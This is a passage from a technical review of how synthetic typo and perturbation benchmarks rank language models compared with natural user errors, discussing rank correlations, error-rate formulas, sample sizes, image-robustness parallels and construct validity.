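GPT-5 checked 2,400 altered questions and found five that had lost information needed for the answer. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of cases, so they probably objected to several percent of the questions it accepted. Part of the performance loss may therefore come from questions that no longer have a clear answer, as in Liu and colleagues' test at the 70% typo rate.

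### Question difficulty and prompt sensitivity

Romanou and colleagues also wanted to know how much of a model's success or failure depends on the wording of a question and how much on its difficulty. They gave each answer a 1 if it was correct and a 0 if not, then split the variance of these values in two:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The first part is large when the model gets some questions right in every version and others wrong in every version. The second part is large when the model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. If the model answers a share p of a question's versions correctly, the variance within that question is p(1 − p). The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total variance.

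Suppose a model answers one question correctly in every version, a second in half of them and a third in none. The variance between questions is 1/6, the average variance within a question is 1/12, and the total is 1/4, so the brittleness score is one third.

The score was about one half for most of the open models and a little over a quarter for Claude and GPT-5. These values are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, and a model may change its answer even when the question stays the same. Hu and colleagues found that answers to unaltered questions flipped at a rate of 7.5%. For a model that is right 75% of the time, flips at that rate would by themselves produce about a fifth of the variance.

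The brittleness score also depends on which changes the testers include, and it counts flips in both directions. If typos cause a model to miss ten questions it would have answered correctly and to get ten others right that it would have missed, its robustness gap is zero but its brittleness score goes up. The score therefore can't replace the gap for ranking models by how much errors hurt them.

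### What the 63% counts

The most quoted result is that a single change alters the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues ranked the models on each benchmark before and after each change. They did this both with the question alone (zero-shot) and with solved examples in front of it (few-shot). These are some of the average Spearman correlations with the clean ranking:

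| Change | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Split words | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Typos | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Dropped stop words | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| New lines at both ends | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The 63% can make the rankings seem less stable than they are, because any difference in the order of six models counts as a change. If only the fourth and fifth models swap places, the ranking has changed, even though 14 of the 15 pairs are still in the same order and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.94.

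The correlations limit how many pairs of models could have changed order. With six models and no ties, each pair that changes order lowers Spearman's correlation by at least 0.057. All 30 published correlations average 0.86, so on average at most 2.5 of the 15 pairs changed order, or about one in six. For typos, the upper limit is about three pairs zero-shot and less than one few-shot.

Tran (2026), in *perturber*, misquotes the figure, saying that the ranking of two models reverses in 63% of cases. That would make a comparison under typos less reliable than a coin toss. Tran also gives the largest loss of accuracy as 12%, possibly from the first version of the Brittlebench paper. The revised version gives about 21%.

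Brittlebench doesn't report a baseline for how often the order of models would change between repeated runs on the clean questions. A rerun alone could swap two models that score nearly the same on a benchmark.

Averaging over the six benchmarks removes most of the movement in the rankings. When prompts include no solved examples, typos and eight of the other changes leave the average order of the six open models unchanged. Each of the remaining six changes swaps two adjacent models.

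Qwen3 32B is the one large exception in the few-shot averages, where prompts include solved examples. Typos lower its score by 18.3 points, twice the next-largest loss, and it drops from first place to fourth. This drop is hard to reconcile with the few-shot typo correlation of 0.95, which allows very little change in the rankings. Without examples, the model loses only 7.5 points, so a problem with the format of its answers seems more likely than an inability to read misspelled words.

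### Synthetic tests that disagree

The published correlations compare each altered test with the clean one, and not the altered tests with one another. The average scores make the second comparison possible. These are zero-shot results for all eight models:

| Model | Clean score | Loss, typos | Loss, dropped stop words | Loss, split words | Loss, random spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.54 | 5.05 | 0.51 | 1.47 |
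| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.28 | 4.56 | 1.90 | 6.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.50 | 5.94 | 0.46 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.27 | 6.84 | 1.64 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.32 | 8.34 | 3.55 | 4.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.49 | 6.99 | 2.38 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.08 | 6.39 | 2.61 | 5.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.32 | 6.15 | 6.28 | 9.42 |

Counting pairs gives the agreement of each test with the typo test, using tau-b for the losses because two models tie:

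| Compared with typos | Tau, noisy scores | Tau-b, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped stop words | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Split words | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Random spaces | 0.79 | −0.18 |

The clean scores also have a tau of 0.93 with the typo scores, so none of the three tests predicts the typo ranking better than the clean benchmark does. The losses are nearly unrelated. By chance, tau for eight models has a standard deviation of about 0.29, and all three values are within 1.5 standard deviations of zero.

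Claude Opus 4.5 accounts for much of the disagreement. It scores highest of the eight models with typos, but below all three Qwen models with random spaces. Its score drops the least of any model with typos and the second most with random spaces.

If two synthetic tests order models differently, at most one can exactly match the order under natural errors. The disagreement doesn't show which test fails to match, and both might. Disagreement is also unsurprising for some of these changes, since few users put runs of up to ten spaces inside words or start a question with five quotation marks. A better check would compare two tests that are both meant to imitate typing.

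### Key slips and letter swaps at the same rate

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of synthetic typo on the same questions and at the same error rate. One program replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard and another swapped two adjacent letters, each in 10% of the words. The questions came from four benchmarks covering reading, everyday physics, story continuation and school arithmetic. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over the four benchmarks.

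| Model | Clean | Key slips | Letter swaps | Loss, key slips | Loss, letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 | 14.7 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 | 13.7 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 | 12.4 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 14.6 | 15.7 |
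| Mistral 7B | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 | 11.2 | 12.9 |

The seven systems rank in almost the same order by their scores under key slips and under letter swaps, with a tau-b of 0.98. But the clean scores predict the letter-swap order just as well, and their tau with the key-slip scores is 0.90. When the systems are ranked by how much their scores drop from clean to noisy text, the two typo tests agree on 13 pairs and disagree on 8, for a tau of 0.24. For example, GPT-5.4 with reasoning is the least robust of the seven under key slips but the third most robust under letter swaps.

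Some of those eight disagreements mean little. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on only 100 questions per benchmark, too few to distinguish a loss of 8.0 points from one of 9.3. They tested the four open models on 1,000 questions per benchmark in three runs, so those figures are steadier. The rankings disagree on three of the six pairs of open models.

The arithmetic results may have less to do with typing than the other results do. For the four open models, swaps lowered arithmetic scores by an average of 24 points and key slips by 13, although swaps did less harm than key slips on the reading questions. Zhu and colleagues find that damaged numbers dominate the arithmetic failures. If their program sometimes turned 48 into 84, the model was answering a different question, and robustness to typos would not have helped. Hu and colleagues protected the numbers in their test, and swaps lowered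 scores on the same arithmetic benchmark by 1.9 points. The two tests used different error settings, but such a large difference suggests that the treatment of digits matters a great deal, even between tests that use the same kind of typo.

### How much typos cost the strongest models

Romanou and colleagues report that typos lower Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by roughly 2%. Across all six multiple-choice benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 loses an average of 4.3 points and GPT-5 loses 9.3. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so that result may not apply to the way most people use it.

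GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in these comparisons, lost 9.3 points from key slips in 10% of words, at least as much as GPT-5 lost from typos in half of them. The benchmarks differ, so this isn't evidence that the newer model is worse. On arithmetic alone, Liu and colleagues had measured a loss of only 1.3 points for GPT-5.2 at a 10% rate, using MulTypo, which doesn't alter digits.

It is not clear whether reasoning before answering helps. For GPT-5.4, it raised the loss from key slips from 9.3 points to 14.7. Romanou and colleagues found a slight benefit for Claude Opus 4.5, whose average loss from typos, dropped stop words and extra spaces fell from 2.8 points to 2.4 when it reasoned step by step. Hu and colleagues found a large benefit for Qwen3 8B, whose loss from key slips fell from 6.8 points to 1.8, but they tested it on only 164 arithmetic problems. Switching reasoning on could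 therefore change a ranking by robustness, even if the text and the models stay the same.

### Other suites from 2026

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models, the most of any study here. They had a language model replace words with synonyms in one version of each benchmark and rearrange the sentences in another. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points and rearrangement by 1.6.

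They conclude that such changes disturb rankings on complex tasks. On MMLU, the synonyms hardly changed the ranking. In their published scores, two of the 253 pairs of models change order, and tau-b between the clean and altered rankings is 0.98. Under the rule behind Brittlebench's 63%, this still counts as a changed ranking. On a set of clinical questions with free-form answers, 12 pairs change order and tau-b is 0.90. Most of the models that swap places there scored within a point or two of each other on the clean questions.

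Some of the synonyms also changed more than the style. In one example, the answer "Hierarchy of needs", Abraham Maslow's name for his psychological theory, became "Ladder of necessities". A model that misses this answer has failed to recognise a name not normally used for the theory.

In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used errors closer to those people make. They removed apostrophes or accents from French multiple-choice questions, or added key slips based on the French keyboard. Few typo generators produce apostrophe errors, although these were the most common kind in NoiseQA's sample of Yahoo! posts. The heavier setting changed about 5% of the words when removing apostrophes and 10% for the other two error types. Six Qwen and Gemma models lost between 0.6 and 1.8 points over 3,360 test questions, and their order did not change. At this error rate, the clean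 French questions would have been enough to choose among them.

Japanese typing produces a kind of error that a letter-based generator would miss. Users type a word by its sound, and software converts it into characters, sometimes the wrong ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) includes a question in which the word for "currently" has become "original sin", because both are pronounced "genzai", and a model still answered it correctly. Average accuracy across the models stayed at its clean level of 60.9% with wrong conversions but fell by 6.7 points with replaced letters. A generator that only replaces letters would therefore have overstated the harm from wrong conversions.

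*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested 12 smaller open models with typos, doubled letters and missing letters in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words. It also changed the answer choices, for example by replacing a wrong answer with "None of these". Like the other suites, it generates every change with a program.

Tran's perturber is a tool and does not score models. It offers 68 changes in 11 families, so that two studies can apply the same one. Tran built it because researchers keep rewriting the same typo generators with small differences, so their numbers can no longer be compared. The different results for letter swaps on arithmetic suggest that this is a real problem.

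Tran also had a language model judge the changes. The judge accepted only 74% of the word-level changes as having the same meaning, compared with 99.8% in Brittlebench, but Brittlebench's judge only had to decide whether the original answer still held. In a preview of a study of real models, swapping easily confused words barely affected any model's accuracy but changed about fifty of each model's answers, with roughly as many becoming right as wrong. Such swaps would leave the robustness gap near zero but still raise a brittleness score.

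### When typos suit the grader

Typos can appear to improve a model's accuracy. In an experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the accuracy of Claude Opus fell by 9% as the typo rate rose to 16%, while that of Claude Haiku, a smaller model, rose by 22%. Haiku's answers became shorter, small models from other companies showed no such gain, and Haiku did worse with typos on two other benchmarks. These results count against the experimenters' initial suspicion that garbled text made Haiku put more effort into its answers.

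The grading program caused Haiku's gain. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one answer, and the program ran only the last. As the typos increased, Haiku switched to a single block in about 20% of cases, so the program ran the right code more often. Once the experimenters graded all the blocks, the gain disappeared. Adjusting the grading program raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53%, a bigger difference than most typo tests produce.

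In Brittlebench, by contrast, word-level changes to the programming test HumanEval lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2 to 0.9 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6 to 1.8. The models copied broken words from the prompt into their programs, writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number", so the programs no longer ran. Romanou and colleagues point out that the intended logic was often still correct.

Hu and colleagues avoided this by altering only the task description and leaving the code in the prompt intact. Their typing errors lowered HumanEval scores by at most 2.5 points. The errors were probably also less dense than Brittlebench's, but that can hardly explain the whole difference between this small loss and the near-total collapse on Brittlebench.

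A real user's typo can also end up in a program, so copying isn't purely an artefact. It still complicates a ranking, because the score mixes the ability to understand a misspelled request with the ability to produce output in the form the grader expects. Schmidtová and colleagues had the same problem when misspelled instructions made models add explanations to their translations, which lowered their scores. A synthetic and a natural test could therefore rank models differently only because their graders differ, or similarly because they share a grader.

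### No direct comparison on current models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to rank current language models on both synthetic typos and errors found in users' own text. The suites above test many models, but only on synthetic errors. The MulTypo paper's comparison with human misspellings covered only one model.

The most suitable natural-error data comes from translation. In *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025*, Bawden and Sagot (2025) describe a second version of the set of Reddit posts that Nishimwe and colleagues used. They corrected some of the cleaned versions and the human translations, which cover five languages, and added alternative translations. They also labelled each non-standard stretch of text and aligned it with its cleaned form. A tester could use those labels to create a synthetic version with the same error rate and mix of errors as the posts.

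## Why the two rankings agree or part, and what that says about validity

The table lists comparisons in which the same systems were tested on both synthetic and natural errors. Belinkov and Bisk used inserted misspellings in place of natural errors. Where a slash separates two figures, the synthetic one comes first. The last column gives the tau between clean scores and natural-error scores. A synthetic test is worth running only if its scores have a higher tau with the natural-error scores than the clean scores do.

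| Comparison | Systems | Test items | Words altered | Tau, noisy scores | Tau, gaps | Tau, clean and natural scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichander and colleagues, typing | 4 | 1,190 | 24% / 7% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ravichander and colleagues, speech | 4 | 1,190 | 17% / 31% | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ravichander and colleagues, translation | 4 | 1,190 | 29% / 43% | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Ravichander and colleagues, versions of BERT, typing | 7 | 1,190 | 24% / 7% | 0.00 | – | 0.48 |
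| Ye and colleagues, three routes averaged | 8; 12 | 1,190 | as above | 0.82; 0.91 | – | 0.68; 0.53 |
| Wu and colleagues, speech | 6 | 1,002 | 20% / 27% | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Belinkov and Bisk, German | 3 | 1,400 | 100% / 40% | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Belinkov and Bisk, Czech | 3 | 1,000 | 100% / 51% | −1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Belinkov and Bisk, retrained versions | 9 | 800 to 1,400 | 100% / 40% to 51% | 0.00 to 0.22 | 0.28 to 0.44 | −0.72 to −0.56 |
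| Náplava and colleagues, translation | 3 | – / 2,223 | – | 1 | – | −0.33 |
| Peters and Martins, German posts and English posts | 4 | 1,000 / 583 to 1,967 | 10% to 100% / 7% to 18% | – | 0.67 to 1 | 1 |
| Tasawong and colleagues, search | 10 | 6,980 / 60 | one per query | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| Zhuang and Zuccon, search | 9 | 6,980 / 60 | one per query | 1 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, search | 7 | 6,980 / 60 | one per query | 0.98 | – | 0.49 |
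| Sidiropoulos and colleagues, spoken search | 3 | 700 | 21% / 40% | 1 | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues, voice assistants | 10 | 636 / 200 | – | 0.73 | 0.62 (8 systems) | 0.79 (8 systems) |

A dash means no figure is available. For Peters and Martins, the last column compares the clean scores with the order of the gaps. The table omits the twelve translators of Wang and colleagues because some of their scores look wrong.

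Systems not trained on errors mostly rank in the same order by score on both tests, though Belinkov and Bisk's Czech translators are a clear exception. Rankings by gap agree less well. The lowest taus come from systems that differ mainly in the noise they were trained on, but the search systems also differ in this way and their rankings agree closely. No system in the table is newer than 2024.

### A formula for the noisy score

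A simple formula accounts for most of this pattern:

noisy score = clean score − error rate × average sensitivity

A model's sensitivity to a kind of error is the number of points it would lose if every word contained one. Its average sensitivity weights each kind of error by its share of the error mix. A model with an average sensitivity of 60 loses 3 points when 5% of the words contain errors.

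In an invented example, model A scores 90 on clean text and has a sensitivity of 60, while model B scores 88 and has a sensitivity of 30.

| Error rate | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 88 |
| 5% | 87 | 86.5 |
| 25% | 75 | 80.5 |

Model A leads when 5% of words are misspelled, and model B leads when 25% are. They tie at an error rate of 2 ÷ (60 − 30), or 6.7%, where A's extra loss from misspellings equals its lead on clean text. If users misspell 5% of their words but 25% of the words in the benchmark are misspelled, B will rank first on the benchmark even though A works better for those users.

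Real systems do switch order as the error rate rises. In Karpukhin and colleagues' Czech results, the translator trained on clean text is ahead when 1.6% of the words are misspelled (26.63 to 26.51) and behind when 6.1% are (24.31 to 24.91). The synthetic typing results imply that RoBERTa overtakes BERT at a word error rate of only 1.6%, because BERT leads by just 0.24 points on clean text. Both typing sets have error rates well above that, so RoBERTa ranks first on both.

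However, the error rate cannot change the order of the gaps. In the formula, a gap is the error rate times the average sensitivity, so doubling the rate doubles every gap. This fits Belinkov and Bisk's Czech results, where the scores are in opposite orders but the gaps are in partly the same order. If two tests order the gaps differently, the cause must be the error mix or something outside the formula.

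The mix can reverse the order of the gaps by itself. Suppose that A is sensitive to key slips and B to phonetic errors:

| Model | Sensitivity to key slips | Sensitivity to phonetic errors | Average, key slips only | Average, 20% slips and 80% phonetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 30 | 38 |

On a test with only key slips, B looks twice as robust as A. With the mixed errors, A is more robust, because its average is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 and B's is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 40 = 38. B is more robust only when key slips make up more than half of the errors. In the Yahoo! Answers posts, Ravichander and colleagues attributed only a quarter of the errors to typing of any kind. If A also scores 2 points higher on clean text, it scores higher than B on the mixed errors at every error rate.

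The translation models trained on keyboard typos are a real example of this uneven sensitivity. In search, by contrast, Zhuang and Zuccon chose real queries with the same kinds of errors that their generator produces, and the gaps on real and synthetic queries agree with a tau of up to 0.91.

The formula can also be checked against the NoiseQA scores. Scaling each model's synthetic typing loss down from a word error rate of 23.9% to 7.4% predicts scores on the retyped questions:

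| Model | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 67.6 | 68.3 |
| BiDAF-ELMo | 71.8 | 73.3 |
| BERT | 81.2 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa | 82.1 | 83.4 |

The predictions are 0.6 to 1.5 points too low, which is fairly good for a generator that makes only one kind of error. The same calculation for speech, scaling up from 16.6% to 30.7%, gives scores 3.4 to 5.2 points too high, because the errors in the human recordings were also more damaging.

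### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that losses grow in proportion to the error rate. This is nearly true at ordinary rates for the translation systems that Karpukhin and colleagues trained on clean text. The German system loses 0.61 BLEU points per percentage point of misspelled words when 2.4% of words are misspelled, 0.65 at 9.7% and 0.55 at 39.4%. The French and Czech figures also stay level at first and then fall, probably because a translation that is already bad has fewer points left to lose. *Control+Shift* (2024) found a similar pattern in image recognition. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the test images differed more from the training images, and it fell more slowly for models trained on altered images.

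Current language models may behave differently. Hu and colleagues found that the curve stays flat up to an error rate of about 12%. If this is typical, most natural text falls in the flat part, where the models' gaps are all close to zero and a synthetic test has hardly any ranking to predict.

The combined effect of several kinds of error may also differ from the sum of their separate effects. When Romanou and colleagues applied changes to the same questions in pairs, Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU fell by up to about 45%, far more than from any single change, and the loss depended on which change came first. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, three kinds of noise together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. With all three combined, 12.3% of Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts changed, compared with 4.3%, 10.6% and 10.7% under each kind alone.

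Sensitivity depends on the task as well as the model. Kostić and colleagues found that when synonyms replaced words in MMLU, larger models' scores tended to fall more than smaller models' (size and loss correlated at 0.84), but on the reading test SQuAD they tended to fall less (−0.47). Part of the MMLU result may be because some small models already score close to chance, so their scores have little room to fall.

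Even within one task, a model's loss of accuracy can depend on which answers are correct. The models in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* had to judge whether each of 3,822 answers leaned towards a stereotype. With typos, Llama changed 240 neutral verdicts to biased and only 2 biased verdicts to neutral. It would therefore appear very sensitive to typos if most of a test's correct verdicts were neutral, and hardly sensitive if most were not.

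### Error rates in benchmarks and in real text

Most synthetic tests alter far more words than people do. The table lists synthetic and natural data by error rate. The natural figures are not fully comparable, because some count only misspellings while others include abbreviations or grammatical errors.

| Text | Kind of error | Share of words |
|---|---|---|
| English Reddit comments | Natural | 2.2% |
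| Essays by native English-speaking students | Natural | 4.7% |
| Essays by native Czech pupils | Natural | 5.8% |
| English social media posts | Natural | 6.9% |
| Retyped NoiseQA questions | Natural | 7.4% |
| MulTypo's lowest rate; Zhu and colleagues | Synthetic | 10% |
| Essays by second-language learners of Czech | Natural | 22.1% |
| NoiseQA key slips | Synthetic | 23.9% |
| Text messages | Natural | about 25% |
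| Romanou and colleagues, typos | Synthetic | 50% |
| MulTypo's highest rate | Synthetic | 70% |
| Belinkov and Bisk, key slips | Synthetic | 100% |

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* treats a noise setting of 0.3 as the closest to authentic user text. That is too high for typos. The paper relies partly on the text-message study behind the table's 25%, but many non-standard spellings in text messages are deliberate, while the paper's typo program inserts key slips, swaps and deletions. The paper also cites a study that found about a quarter of the words on Twitter were missing from a dictionary. That study found 17% missing in edited English too, so informal writing accounts for only about 8 percentage points of the Twitter figure, which is close to the 6.9% in the table.

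The setting is the probability that the program attempts an edit, not the share of text altered. The share of tokens that changed ranged from 16% with missing punctuation to 47% with typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation combined. The paper describes this combination as the condition closest to real user text, although its share of altered words is nearly twice that in the text-message study. The paper acknowledges that nobody calibrated the mix against a collection of real writing.

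At high error rates, differences in sensitivity can outweigh differences in ability. When two models' sensitivities differ by 30 points, errors in 2.2% of the words can overturn a lead on clean text of at most 0.7 points, errors in 7.4% a lead of 2.2 points, and errors in 50% a lead of 15 points. A generator that alters half of the words can therefore reorder models that users' own errors would leave in the same order as on clean text. Lowering the rate fixes this but makes the losses small, and ranking small losses takes many test items.

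### How many items a ranking needs

Suppose that two models answer the same questions and that on 10% of them exactly one model is right. If one model is truly a point better, it wins about 5.5% of the questions and loses 4.5%. Telling such a split from an even one takes roughly

n = 7.84 × d ÷ δ²

questions, where d is the share of questions that only one of the models gets right and δ is the true difference in their scores, both written as fractions. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

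| True difference | One model right on 10% of items | One model right on 20% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 items | 15,700 items |
| 2 points | 2,000 items | 3,900 items |
| 5 points | 310 items | 630 items |

The largest natural set in the opening table has 2,223 items, so none of the natural sets could reliably separate models that are one point apart. Ranking models by gap is even harder. If two models independently flip 7.5% of their answers between identical runs, the rate Hu and colleagues measured, detecting a one-point difference between their gaps takes about 11,800 items, even before the errors in the text add any variation.

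Many items in natural sets contain no error, so they don't measure robustness. Only about half of the retyped NoiseQA questions differ from the originals, so a one-point difference between two gaps over the whole set is a difference of nearly two points on the altered questions. A tester could get the same information by scoring only the altered questions, which are about half the set.

Sampling error also limits how high tau can be. If two models' true accuracies differ by one point, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions, a 1,190-question test will rank them in the wrong order about one time in seven. Even a synthetic test that had the true order right would disagree with the natural set on about a seventh of such pairs. A moderate tau among close models is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of error affect models differently. The search comparisons can rely on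 60 real queries because the systems are so far apart, with scores on real typos ranging from .268 to .529 in the results of Tasawong and colleagues.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They ask developers to report the sample size and show that it is large enough to support their comparisons.

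### The same question in image recognition

Image researchers have compared synthetic and natural tests on many more systems. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models that name the object in a photograph, all built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The synthetic tests used pictures altered by programs, which added blur, noise or simulated weather, or made tiny changes designed to fool a model. The natural tests used unaltered photographs that other people had gathered in different ways. One of these tests, ImageNetV2, was an attempt to rebuild the original test set with new pictures.

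Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly for models without special robustness training. To find out whether a model was robust as well as accurate, Taori and colleagues therefore measured how far it departed from that trend:

effective robustness = score on the new test − usual score on the new test for models with the same clean score

In their example, one model falls from 80% on the clean test to 75% on the new one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the new test, but the first loses much less. Suppose models with a clean score of 80% usually get 68% on the new test, and those with 90% usually get 78%. The first model's effective robustness is then +7 points and the second's is −2.

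Taori and colleagues found that image models' robustness to synthetic changes poorly predicted their effective robustness to new photographs. On ImageNetV2, the correlation was 0.24 for blur, noise and similar corruptions and −0.05 for changes designed to fool a model. They cite Belinkov and Bisk's translation results as a parallel. Some single corruptions, such as brightness changes, predicted natural results better than the average did, but none did so consistently.

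Clean scores strongly predict performance elsewhere too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy on clean data was closely linked to accuracy on shifted data for many kinds of images, though less closely for some synthetic corruptions. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested over 350 models on 16 datasets and found that in many cases clean performance alone determined performance on unfamiliar data. Two noisy rankings can therefore agree because both follow the clean one. However, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the link can turn negative when the training labels contain mistakes and the data contain irrelevant features.

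Most text comparisons have too few systems to fit a trend line, but one is almost unnecessary for the search systems because their clean scores are nearly equal. Ranking them by noisy score therefore gives nearly the same order as ranking them by effective robustness. This makes the tau of 0.87 in search better evidence for a synthetic test than the perfect taus for NoiseQA's four models.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that a model's effective robustness can depend on the choice of clean test. On one natural test of small pictures, models trained on ImageNet appeared 3.9 points more robust than expected when the clean test came from a different collection, CIFAR-10. When the trend also accounted for their ImageNet scores, the advantage shrank to 0.6 points. This matters for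 language models because they learn from very different collections of text. A model that saw a clean benchmark in training could instead look fragile, because its clean score would be too high and typos might only remove the benefit of having memorised the questions.

#### Disputes over the image results

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) replied to an early version of Taori and colleagues' paper. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, and every method that had helped with synthetic corruptions also helped with these, so synthetic blur could stand in for real blur. But no method helped on all of their natural tests. Models trained on pictures of North American shopfronts had roughly double the error rate on French ones, and training on altered images did little to help with the unfamiliar architecture.

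The range of corruptions in a test also matters. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, such as blurs and colour changes. Across 21 models, losses from two corruptions in the same group had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for different groups. They then built thousands of synthetic tests at random and compared each with five natural ones. With six corruptions per test, the average correlation with the natural losses was 0.67 when the corruptions came from two groups and 0.72 when they came from all six. With 18 corruptions spread evenly over the groups, it was 0.75. Tests that favoured some groups over others had lower correlations.

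These correlations are much higher than those of Taori and colleagues, probably because Laugros and colleagues used raw losses without subtracting the usual loss at each level of clean accuracy. They do report checking that the clean accuracies were comparable. The effect of variety is the more useful result for typo tests, because many of them contain only one or two kinds of edit.

A synthetic error can also look right and still predict badly. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every part of a street scene. Average scores on synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with scores in real bad weather and darkness, and they conclude that synthetic tests are a reliable proxy. But they compared raw scores, so general ability may explain much of the agreement. The individual results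 are also uneven:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, and synthetic snow was a good predictor although it does not look much like real snow. Similarly, on the one model tested with human misspellings, random typos predicted the loss from those misspellings better than MulTypo's natural-looking typos did.

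### What a typo benchmark can validly measure

Bean and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence for construct validity. A test has face validity if it looks right, which is what MulTypo's raters judged. It has content validity if it covers all the important parts of what it is meant to measure, so a test made only of key slips lacks it. Predictive validity is how well the results forecast later performance. A developer could use a typo benchmark with high predictive validity to identify which model will cope best with users' errors.

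Two further conditions are convergent validity, which means that tests of the same ability agree, and discriminant validity, which means that they agree less with tests of other abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls these conditions the core of construct validity as psychologists first defined it.

Brittlebench's typo test does poorly on both conditions. Its scores agree with those for dropped stop words no better than with the clean scores, so the agreement may reflect only general ability. Its losses hardly agree with those from other word-level changes. Some disagreement is reasonable because dropping words is different from mistyping them, but the losses from key slips and letter swaps also agreed poorly in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. The search tests do well on both conditions, at least for the kinds of typo they share, because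 the synthetic and real rankings agree closely with each other and only weakly with the clean ranking.

Benchmark developers often skip validity checks. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the papers they reviewed gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid, 35.2% compared it with similar benchmarks, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. For a typo benchmark, the comparison with a realistic setting is the most important, because a benchmark built with another typo generator may share its faults.

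Natural-error benchmarks only approximate real use. NoiseQA's retyped and translated questions did not come from users, and the same translation models ranked differently across Nishimwe and colleagues' collections of real posts. So even if a synthetic test ranked models exactly as one natural set did, that would not show that it predicts their order on another.

#### Stress tests and forecasts

Synthetic tests are better justified as controlled stress tests. The tester knows the original text and exactly what the program changed, can raise the error rate until a model fails, and can vary one kind of error at a time. Ravichander and colleagues isolated the effect of missing punctuation this way. A developer can repeat such a test after every change to a system and add enough examples to make the sampling error acceptably small.

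High error rates are reasonable for this purpose. Some users make far more errors than average, and a rate near 25% is not extreme for people writing in a second language. A model that fails at that rate has a weakness worth fixing even if most users never trigger it. Taori and colleagues also say their results are no reason to stop studying synthetic changes, some of which matter in themselves, such as an attacker's deliberate changes to a picture.

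To forecast how models will perform on users' writing, a benchmark has to resemble that writing in its error rate, its mix of errors, the words they fall in and the surrounding text. A mismatch in any of these can mislead a developer. For example, one spelling corrector helped with synthetic typos but made translations of real Reddit comments worse.

Separate results for each kind of error and each error rate would support better forecasts than a single typo score. With them, a developer could count the errors in a sample of users' messages, weight the losses to match, as the formula does, and test the prediction on a few hundred of those messages.
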